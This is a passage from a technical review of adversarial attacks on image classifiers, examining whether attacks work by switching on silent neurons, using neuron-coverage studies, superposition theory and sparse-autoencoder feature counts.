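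To test this more widely, Dong and colleagues identified the real images and the adversarial images that activated each neuron most strongly. They compared the classes of the real images with the true classes of the adversarial images and with their target classes. The more consistently a neuron responded to a narrow group of related classes, the less its real images' classes matched the true classes of its adversarial images and the more they matched the target classes. A neuron that responds to yellow things in general would be less affected than one that responds to birds.

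Dong and colleagues conclude that these neurons never detected objects, only patches that help to tell classes apart. That may go too far, since a detector can work well on photographs and still be easy to fool. Either way, a rising "bird" neuron reflects the class that the network is moving towards, not anything a person could see in the picture. The rise is also partly expected, because raising a neuron that feeds the bird class helps an attack that aims at "bird".

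Many of the neurons in these cases probably started at or near zero, because a bird-head detector should respond weakly to most pictures without birds. This is an inference, because Dong and colleagues don't compare a neuron's output on the adversarial image with its output on the original.

### Closer to the target class

Together, these rises and falls make the attacked image resemble the target class inside the network. Dong and colleagues measured this in the last convolutional layer with two ratios. The first is the distance from an adversarial image to real images of its original class, divided by the usual distance among those real images. The second is the distance from the adversarial image to real images of the target class, divided by the usual distance between the two classes. An ordinary image of the original class would score about 1 on both.

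| Network | Distance to original class | Distance to target class |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 |

In all three networks, the attack moved the image away from its own class and towards the target. Dong and colleagues then retrained the networks on adversarial images, penalizing any difference between the activations of an image and its attacked version. After retraining, the first ratio fell to about 0.98, the second rose to around 0.9, and the neurons went back to responding to what the pictures showed. But this test used adversarial images made to fool the original networks, and the retrained networks classified 41% to 46% of them correctly, so part of the improvement reflects attacks that no longer worked.

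Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, found the same movement in a DenseNet for CIFAR-10. They used JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a lot. Attacked images produced activations closer to the centre of the target class's cluster than clean images from other classes did. This held when they looked only at channels that help to predict the class, but not when they looked at randomly chosen channels.

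Attacked images evidently still differ from ordinary members of the target class in some of the channels that matter for that class. Granda and colleagues trained a detector that used fewer than 2% of the DenseNet's 3,272 channels and distinguished attacked images from clean ones with 88% to 95% accuracy, depending on the attack.

The kind of change is even harder to identify from distances than from peaks. Suppose an image's coordinates are the activations of two units, the first for the true class and the second for the target class, and the target cluster's centre is at (0, 4). An image at (3, 2) is about 3.6 away. If the first unit switches off, the image moves to (0, 2) and the distance falls to 2. If the second unit, which was already on, rises to 4, the image moves to (3, 4) and the distance falls to 3. Both changes bring the image closer to the target cluster without switching on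 an inactive unit.

### Large changes that may not matter

Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, looked for the layer at which a network's activations for an image and its attacked version diverge. In a small network for handwritten digits, they compared a 0 with an attacked version that the network classified as a 9. The activations were similar through the second convolutional layer but differed sharply in the third. Only one of the second layer's eight channels showed a marked change in peak activation, compared with many of the third layer's sixteen.

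Four of those sixteen channels changed in the direction that separates ordinary 0s from ordinary 9s, but none of the four was among the most active for either digit. Several others changed a lot, with no apparent connection to the difference between the two digits. Cantareira and colleagues saw something similar when they made a larger network, MobileNet V2, mistake a giant panda for a kelpie dog. In the layer they examined, the strongest outputs stayed the same, while channels with mid-range outputs changed. (That layer has no ReLU, so its channels can be negative and have no off state.) They warn that a large change in a unit does not show that the unit is responsible for the new label. Showing that would require an intervention, such as masking the unit.

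### Where the rises start

If a ReLU unit's output falls, the unit must have been active before the attack, because its lowest possible output is zero. A rise doesn't show this, since the unit could have started at zero. The weakened detectors for snow, lamps and plane wheels were therefore already active when the attack changed them. We don't know how many of them fell to zero, but if their falls contribute to the wrong label, an attack does not work only by switching on inactive neurons.

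A rise in activation doesn't show whether a detector was inactive before the attack. The bed and sofa detectors may have been silent on the ski resort image, or they may have been responding weakly to something else in it. Which is true could depend on how similar the two classes are. An attack that changes the classification from cat to dog can strengthen detectors that already respond to fur and feet. Changing it from school bus to bird may require switching on many more detectors, because the ones needed for a bird were probably silent on the bus image. None of these studies compares the detectors' starting levels for similar and dissimilar target classes.

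## Does making silent units fire make an attack more successful?

If attacks work by switching on silent units, deliberately switching on more of them should make attacks succeed more often. Several groups have tried something close to this, though most wanted to improve neural network testing rather than find the cause of adversarial errors.

### Bugs in unused neurons

Pei and colleagues compare testing a neural network to testing software. They describe a program with a bug in a branch that runs only when the input is one particular number, so random tests will almost never reach it. A neural network may similarly go wrong only when an unusual combination of neurons fires. In their example, a network that tells cars from faces has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. If it mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, ordinary test photographs are unlikely to reveal the error,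 because few of them show red-nosed faces.

Software engineers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. This says little about a neural network, because every image passes through the same code. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line for all 15 networks that Pei and colleagues examined. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one image in a test set $T$:

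$$\text{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all neurons. (The formula printed in their paper requires a neuron to exceed the threshold on every image. Coverage could then only fall as one adds images, but in their results it rises.)

Their tool, DeepXplore, starts with an image to which several networks give the same label $c$. It changes the image step by step to make one network, $j$, disagree with the others, and also tries to activate a neuron $n$ that no earlier test has activated. The quantity it increases is

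$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's output. Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero removes the push to activate new neurons. Pei and colleagues compared the two settings in three runs, each with 2,000 handwritten digits.

| Run | Errors found without the push | Errors found with it | Coverage without | Coverage with |
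|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Pushing silent units to fire raised coverage slightly, but the tool found 10% to 14% fewer errors. Pei and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in their method, because they wanted more varied errors rather than more errors. They measured variety by how far the pixels moved from the original image. In this experiment, however, the tool could only brighten or darken the whole image, so more variety meant only a larger change in brightness.

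The experiment is also a weak test of switching on silent units. If $n$ is a ReLU unit at exactly zero, $f_n$ has no gradient, so the extra term does not directly help the tool switch it on. The term works directly only on neurons that are already slightly active but below the threshold (0.25 here).

DeepXplore finds thousands of errors, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such successes probably come from the search for errors and not from high coverage. The table fits that explanation, since the search worked better without the coverage term.

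### Do adversarial images use more of the network?

Pei and colleagues compared equal numbers of inputs and found that those generated by DeepXplore covered 34.4% more neurons than random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs. The adversarial inputs therefore covered only slightly more neurons than the random ones.

*DeepGauge* reports a similar result for three small digit classifiers and two ImageNet networks. Adding an adversarial version of every test image left neuron coverage almost unchanged at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

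*DeepGauge* also proposes finer measures, and most of these did rise. One of them, strong neuron activation coverage, is the share of neurons that exceed their highest output on any training image.

| Network | Test images only | With FGSM images | With BIM images | With Carlini-Wagner images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 4.6% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 7.0% | 13.1% | 5.4% |

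A neuron that was silent throughout training and fires on an adversarial image would count towards this measure. But it would usually also raise ordinary coverage at a threshold of zero, which hardly changed. Most of the increase must therefore come from neurons that also fire on ordinary images but fire harder on adversarial ones than they ever did in training. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes smaller changes to the image, produced almost none of these extreme outputs, so attacks seem able to succeed without them.

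Some of the other increases may be due only to the larger number of images. One measure counts the different combinations of most active neurons across the layers. In VGG-19, it rose from 4,999 to 9,989 when the number of images went from 5,000 to 10,000, and another 5,000 ordinary photographs might have raised it as much. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that adding adversarial texts to the original ones raised nearly every coverage measure, though not where the original texts already covered all the neurons.

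Later papers describe these early findings in ways that seem to conflict. Harel-Canada and colleagues write in one place that adversarial images raised most of the measures in *DeepGauge*, and in another that earlier work found no significant change in neuron coverage. Both statements are right, because the first concerns the finer measures and the second concerns ordinary coverage. In *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) credit *DeepXplore* with suggesting that attacks exploit parts of a network left unused in training. But Pei and colleagues complained in *DeepXplore* that adversarial images, like random ones, exercise too little of the network.

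### Pushing a whole layer towards uniform activity

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested more systematically whether raising coverage helps an attack. They added a term to the Carlini-Wagner attack that rewards even activity within a layer:

$$\min_\delta \; \alpha L + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_l D\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

$L$ is the loss that drives the label change, $\text{out}_l$ contains the activations of layer $l$, and $U$ is a uniform distribution. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the layer's activity is from uniform and is zero when all its neurons are equally active. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this divergence counts relative to $L$. They added the same kind of term to PGD.

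They attacked eight networks. Four classify handwritten digits, two (ResNet56 and DenseNet121) classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and two predict the steering angle of a car. Each combination of network, attack and settings produced a test suite of 100 attacked images, for a total of 2,095 suites. The average share of images on which the attack succeeded fell steadily as the weight increased:

| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
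|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

Harel-Canada and colleagues then calculated the correlation between coverage and attack success for each network, under each of the two attacks and at each of four thresholds. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or more). They were 0.76 and 0.75, and both came from the ten-layer digit classifier FCNet10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Another 33 correlations were negative, and eight had no value, probably because the success rate never varied.

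ResNet56 is a more interesting exception, because it is a convolutional network that classifies photographs and its correlations were fairly consistent.

| Network and attack | Threshold 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, Carlini-Wagner | −0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| ResNet56, PGD | −0.11 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| FCNet10, Carlini-Wagner | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| DenseNet121, Carlini-Wagner | −0.83 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.13 |

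In ResNet56, the more successful suites tended to push more units above a fifth of their layer's range. At a threshold of zero, which matches the definition of "on" used here, the correlation was negative, but it rests on tiny differences. Before any attack, 95.07% of units already fired on at least one of the 100 images, and the attacks raised this share by at most 0.4% of its value. Nearly all the units behind the positive correlations must therefore have fired on some image before the attack, though they may have been silent on the particular images where the attack raised them.

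Other settings could also produce such a correlation. The suites differ in the weight $\lambda$, the layers it applied to and, for PGD, the perturbation size, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Even 0.1 is about three times the limit of 8/255 in many CIFAR-10 studies. A larger perturbation fools a network more often and probably also disturbs more units, so coverage and success could rise together even if activating more units did not help the attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and did not test causation.

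A further experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues suggests why forcing neurons to fire helps some attacks but not others. They perturbed 30 correctly classified images of each digit to raise coverage. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, and 45% of all the predictions were now "8". Ordinary 8s activate more of this network's neurons than any other digit does, while 1s and 6s activate few. Activating more neurons may therefore help an attacker get a 1 classified as an 8, but it should make it harder to get an 8 classified as a 1.

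### Attacking with coverage alone

Piat and colleagues also tried coverage as the attacker's only goal. Their version of coverage is high when a neuron's pre-activations (its values before the ReLU) are spread evenly across a fixed range over a batch of images. Because it uses pre-activations, silent units do not block its gradient in their own layer. They attacked ordinarily trained networks that classify house numbers, clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10 images, and measured the networks' remaining accuracy.

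| Attack | House numbers | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| Random noise | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| Coverage only | 92% | 91% | 81% |
| PGD | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| PGD with coverage | 90% | 88% | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 27% | 9% | 14% |
| Carlini-Wagner with coverage | 71% | 59% | 57% |

The coverage attack did about as little harm as random noise, and adding coverage to PGD made PGD nearly harmless. The second result is probably due more to the weight on coverage than to silent units. Piat and colleagues multiplied the coverage term by 100 because that value worked well in training, and PGD with this term behaved almost exactly like the attack on coverage alone. A smaller weight might have weakened the attack much less. Their measure also rewards a neuron for taking a wide range of negative values, but a ReLU unit stays off when its input is negative.

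They also tested whether neurons left unused in training make a network vulnerable. Networks trained to have high coverage kept 47%, 18% and 28% of their predictions correct under PGD on the three datasets, roughly twice the figures for ordinary training. Training on PGD images gave 88%, 91% and 71%. Using more neurons in training helped somewhat, but also made the networks more sensitive to the coverage attack, which now lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81% to 58%.

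Studies of other coverage methods reached similar conclusions. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* that generating test images guided by coverage revealed fewer errors than ordinary gradient attacks did. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) replicated this result in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* and concluded that improving coverage does not make a network more robust.

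### Why an attack can switch units without changing coverage

These results are good evidence against the idea that attackers gain by activating as much of a network as possible. They are much weaker evidence about whether silent units matter in an individual attack, because coverage pools many images. Suppose a unit fires on only 3% of images. The chance that it fires at least once in a suite of 100 is

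$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

Such a unit will usually count as covered before the attack begins, so coverage stays the same if the attack switches it on in 50 more images.

An attack could even switch every unit without changing coverage. For example, one image might activate units 1 to 50 and another might activate units 51 to 100. If an attack gives each image the other's pattern, every unit switches on in one image and off in the other, but coverage is 100% both before and after.

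Real classes differ in this way too. In LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that an image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, and two images of different digits had about 46. To give an 8 the usual pattern of a 4, an attack would have to switch on roughly 38 neurons and switch off about as many. Ordinary 4s already activate those 38, so the coverage of a test set that includes 4s wouldn't change. (An attack probably doesn't need to reproduce the whole pattern. Pei and colleagues also give no activation threshold for this comparison.)

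The definition of a neuron also matters here. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in the same steering network in which Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669. Pei and colleagues probably count each channel as one neuron, which can hide switching on or off at individual positions.

Attack success may also have fallen from 65% to 35% because the uniformity term competes with the attack's own goal for the same small perturbation. The term lowers strong units as well as raising weak ones. If a layer's outputs are 4, 0, 0 and 0, moving them towards 1, 1, 1 and 1 takes up to 3 away from the strongest unit. When that unit supports the wrong class, lowering it weakens the attack. The drop in success could come from lowering strong units, raising weak ones, or both.

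So an attack doesn't need to switch on many silent units, and trying to do so often makes it less successful. A few well-chosen ones could still change the label. In the earlier worked example, unit C switched on and contributed 30% of the margin change, yet in a layer of 4,096 units, one such unit would raise coverage by at most 0.02 percentage points.

### Comparing the attack with random noise

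*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues, 2023) compared coverage under an attack with coverage under random noise. It used DLFuzz, a testing tool that lowers the score of the original class and raises both the scores of the next-highest classes and the outputs of selected neurons. DLFuzz found adversarial versions of 48% of a random sample of ImageNet photographs. The noise for each adversarial image was Gaussian, with the same mean and standard deviation as the perturbation.

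As Renkhoff and colleagues fed more images to VGG-16, coverage grew only slightly faster with the adversarial images than with the noisy ones. Making neurons fire was an explicit part of this attack's objective, so an ordinary attack such as PGD might well have no advantage over noise. The researchers also made heatmaps of the image regions that each layer relied on. The attack changed these heatmaps far more than the noise did, even though it didn't activate many more neurons in total.

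### Measuring the change in a single image

A more recent proposal avoids pooling by comparing two versions of the same image. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, define the neuron coverage change rate as the amount by which the outputs of chosen neurons change when one adds a little random noise. In their main experiments, they measured this as a Euclidean distance:

$$\text{NCCR}(x) = \|F(x+\eta) - F(x)\|_2$$

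where $F(x)$ lists the neurons' outputs and $\eta$ is the noise. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the rate was clearly higher for an ordinarily trained network than for two networks trained on adversarial images. Within one network, it also tended to be higher for adversarial images than for clean ones, although the two ranges overlapped. Pu and colleagues explain this by the position of adversarial images, which usually lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small disturbance can change the label again.

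Despite its name, this version of the measure doesn't count neurons that cross a threshold, so a high rate could come entirely from neurons that were already on. It also measures the response to noise, not to the attack. It would be more relevant to the question if it used the attacked image instead of the noisy one and calculated the change separately for neurons that start at zero and neurons that don't.

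## Does the answer change when features are counted instead of neurons?

Counting neurons is most informative if each neuron stands for one thing, and many don't. Channel 403 in Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 responded to a cat's face in one photograph and to dogs' feet in others. Conversely, a property such as "furry" may correspond to a mixture of activity across dozens of units, none of which responds to fur alone. Many researchers therefore count features instead. A feature in this sense is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, or in other words a fixed recipe for how much each unit contributes. If $h$ is the list of a layer's activations, then

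$$h = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + b$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ is its strength on this image and $b$ is a constant.

A layer of $n$ units can hold at most $n$ features if their directions are all at right angles to one another, but it can hold more if the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this overlap, called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images, because few features are then present at once to interfere with one another.

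### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two ReLU units and the next layer reads three features from them. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.8). The next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the two outputs with the feature's direction, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. Subtracting 1 removes the weak signals that arise only because the directions overlap.

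| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |

Both units were on before the attack, and neither changed by more than 0.2. But C's sum rose from 0.96 to 1.18, so the attack added a feature without switching on any unit in this layer. An attack can also switch on a unit without adding a feature. If unit 2 goes from 0 to 0.1 while unit 1 stays at 1.2, C's sum is only 0.80, which is too low for the feature to appear.

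(If the next layer has a unit that computes C, that unit does switch on.)

The disturbance that one feature causes in the reading of another is called interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature $j$, before any threshold, as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

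where $v_j$ is the feature's direction. The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is what leaks in from all the others. In the example, A leaks 60% of its strength into C. On ordinary images the leaks stay small, but an attacker can line them up. Raising 500 features by 0.02 each, when each overlaps with the target feature by 0.1, adds 500 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the target's reading. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many small pixel changes, applied to features.

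### Testing the idea in toy networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. Networks can learn negative biases, like the −1 above, that suppress the usual amount of interference, but an attacker can coordinate the interference to exceed that amount and activate false features. These feed into the next layer, where interference can again exceed what the biases suppress, so errors build up with depth.

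They tested this in a toy network whose input is a list of 100 features. The network squeezes the list into 20 hidden units and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The network represents more features in its 20 hidden units when those features are rarer in the training data. Each learned feature adds about 1 to the sum of the squared weights, so dividing that sum by 20 gives the number of features per hidden unit. The attack adds a little noise to the input and then takes one gradient step that increases the recovery error, with a size limit of 10% of the average input's length.

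Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks with different levels of sparsity. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues, using a different attack, had already seen vulnerability more than triple as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These were more robust and held fewer features per hidden unit. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Attacks activated many interfering features at once in the ordinary network but not in the robust one.

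The toy network's hidden layer has no ReLU, so it has no inactive units for an attack to switch on. The false features in the network's output come from shifts in the values of its hidden units. The attacker also changes the 100 features directly, whereas someone attacking a photograph can change only pixels.

Stevinson and colleagues built a toy classifier in which they could calculate the best attack in advance. Each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network passes the evidence through $m$ hidden units. To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, the best small perturbation is

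$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights from input to hidden units and $w_k - w_j$ is the same difference between class weights that appears in the margin formula. PGD found nearly this perturbation by itself. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.92 to 0.97 in networks of different sizes, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

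An attacker following the formula raises the inputs whose directions point towards the target and also lowers those whose directions point away from it. An attack can therefore exploit interference without increasing the number of active features.

### From toys to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in photographs by training vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score. They predicted such side effects from the overlaps between class weights, leaving out the true and target classes, which would have matched trivially. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and perturbation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten.

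So interference between classes explains the side effects well in a narrow layer and poorly in a wide one. A network can also compress its features without a deliberately narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

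If superposition were the main cause, training on attacked images should reduce it in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity over many images:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$, while one feature with 97% of the activity and three with 1% each give about 1.2. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut $F$ by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. It generally lowered $F$ in small networks with hard tasks and raised it in large networks with easy tasks.

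A later replication supports Gorton and Lewis, but only for the toy network. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave the network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it discard exactly the weak ones. The set-up makes this result likely because, at a sparsity of 0.88, the attacker's budget is about 1 and a weak feature can never exceed 0.2, so the attack can easily overwhelm it.

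### How a sparse autoencoder counts features

In a toy network the features are known in advance. In a real one, researchers have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that converts a layer's activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$ and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

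Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total activity in $z$, and penalising it pushes most entries to zero. The number of nonzero entries, written $L_0$, is the number of active features.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) also describes a TopK version, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries. The number of active features is then $k$ for practically every image, attacked or not, so only a version without a fixed $k$ can show whether an attack activates more features.

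### Counting features in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis trained both versions on the activations of ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, with eight features for every channel. They first compared an ordinary network with three that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. At the same number of active features, the autoencoder reconstructed activations better as the networks became more robust. They interpreted this as a sign that more robust networks have less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

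They then counted the active features in 100,000 images of each kind. The ratios in brackets compare each attack with clean images.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 (1.28×) | 40.4 (1.12×) |
| Block 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 (1.29×) | 42.1 (1.28×) |
| Block 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 (1.10×) | 75.9 (1.23×) |
| Block 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 (1.03×) | 101.5 (1.39×) |
| Block 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 (1.02×) | 351.4 (2.79×) |

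FGSM raises the feature count by more than a quarter at the start of the network, but the excess nearly vanishes by the last block. PGD does the opposite, starting with a lower count and ending with 225 extra features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that iterative attacks like PGD are better at exploiting interference that has accumulated over the layers. That would fit with PGD's ability to use units that became active during earlier steps.

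The extra active features under FGSM in the early layers may have little to do with the wrong label, since those layers respond to fine texture of any kind. The 2% rise in the last block is a net figure, so it could mean that two features appeared, or that 60 disappeared and 62 others appeared. If FGSM fooled the network on most of these images, an attack can succeed without a large increase in the number of active features.

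It is also somewhat unclear which network Gorton and Lewis used. The four blocks they describe have 256 to 2,048 channels, which matches ResNet-50, while the last block of ResNet-18 has 512. In September 2025 they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images.

### Could the extra features be artefacts?

At least two things other than interference could raise the feature count. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may describe unusual ones badly, and random noise might also raise the count. Gorton and Lewis report neither the reconstruction error on attacked images nor a count for random noise.

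Larger activations could well account for part of the increase in block 4. Suppose a feature's weighted sum is 0.8 and its bias is −1, so it is off. If an attack doubles every activation in the layer, the sum becomes 1.6 and the feature comes on at 0.6, even though the activations keep the same proportions. Bai and colleagues found that PGD generally raised the average activations in the penultimate layer of their networks.

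The autoencoder may also lack the right feature. In the two-unit example, suppose it has learned A and B but not C. If an attack produces activity purely in C's direction, the autoencoder can reconstruct it perfectly as 0.6 of A plus 0.8 of B. This gives a count of two features where the network has one. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a correct count, though a high error would suggest the count may be wrong.

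Stevinson and colleagues ran the closest thing to a control, in exploratory work on a vision transformer with ready-made autoencoders. They took 10,000 photographs that the network classified correctly and made adversarial and random-noise versions of them. Then they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network.

| Input | Accuracy without autoencoder | With it at layers 2, 5 or 8 | With it at layer 11 |
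|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 1–2% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The attack mostly still worked, so the reconstructions must contain most of what makes the network go wrong. At layer 11, near the output, the autoencoder lowered the network's accuracy by 13 to 14 percentage points on clean and noisy images, but it also restored the right label on 11% of the attacked ones. Stevinson and colleagues also plotted how many features each kind of image activated, but they offer those plots as a starting point for later work rather than a finding. A transformer is also a different kind of network from ResNet18.

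Other studies give reasons to be careful with such counts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single direction accounted for 96% of the variation in one vision model's activations. The autoencoders missed only 1.3% of the total variation but 34% of the image content. When the study trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starts, only 29% of the features in one had a close match in another. The number of active features may be more stable than the features themselves, but that number is hard to interpret if most features change from one run to the next.

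Olson and colleagues tested how well autoencoder features hold up on unfamiliar images. A simple classifier that used a ResNet's own activations got 80.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, and one that used the autoencoder's features got 78.3%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, the figures were 5.0% and 2.6%. The autoencoder's features lost about two percentage points on both sets, but on ImageNet-A that was almost half of the correct answers. Two other networks did better with the autoencoder's features than with their own activations on some of the unfamiliar sets.

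Bereska and colleagues also compared clean and attacked images, using their measure of effective features, $F$. They report that the gap "varies unpredictably; sometimes negligible, sometimes substantial". $F$ describes a whole set of images, whereas Gorton and Lewis counted features image by image, so the comparison is not a direct replication. Still, the varying gap suggests that the 2.8-fold increase may not carry over to other networks.

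The increase is good evidence that PGD leaves the last block in a state that clean images rarely produce, but weaker evidence that 225 features the network actually uses have switched on. A convincing test would add random noise that disturbs the last block as strongly as PGD does and check whether the count rises as much.

The total may also be less useful than knowing which features change. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents an attack detector for models that combine images and text. The detector ranks features by how differently they respond to attacked and clean images, and uses only the highest-ranked ones. A feature can rank highly because the attack switches it on or because it was already active and changes strength.

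### New concepts and altered ones

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) looked for features without an autoencoder. They attacked five convolutional networks, including VGG-11, ResNet18 and ResNet50, with targeted BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, producing 42,000 attacked images. They described the channel outputs at each position in a deep layer as a sum of a few recurring patterns, which they call concepts, although people can't always interpret them.

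When the researchers extracted concepts separately from clean and attacked images, they found both new concepts and altered versions of old ones. For instance, they attacked images of fire trucks so that ResNet18 labelled them as taxis. Under the BIM attack, a concept for windshields remained but highlighted different areas of the picture, and another concept had no good counterpart among the clean ones and no obvious meaning. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, every concept in this example had a counterpart, and that attack caused the fewest concept changes in all five networks.

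However, some of the concepts counted as new may not be. Mikriukov and colleagues matched concepts by how much they highlighted the same parts of the image, so an old concept that moves to another part may look new. A concept may also have been present in the clean images but too weak to make the short list. As with the autoencoders, the clearest new concepts come from strong attacks, and a minimal attack can apparently succeed by altering concepts that are already present.

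They then studied the perturbation itself, as it appears inside the network:

$$\tilde\delta = h(x+\delta) - h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$. A small share of directions accounted for half of the variation in these differences, from 1.3% in ResNet50 under Carlini-Wagner to 11.5% in ResNet18 under BIM and PGD. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that a perturbation consists of a few meaningful directions. That seems too strong for the smaller networks, since it took 58% of the directions in ResNet18 to cover 90% of the variation under BIM.

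In a more informative experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues discarded every decrease in activation, split the increases into three components, and gradually added one component at a time to the clean image's activations. One or two of the three components raised the target class's probability and lowered the true class's, though more slowly than the full perturbation did. The remaining component usually favoured the true class. Since each component contains only increases, an attack can apparently work at this depth without switching any units off. The experiment doesn't separate increases that start at zero from increases in units that were already active.

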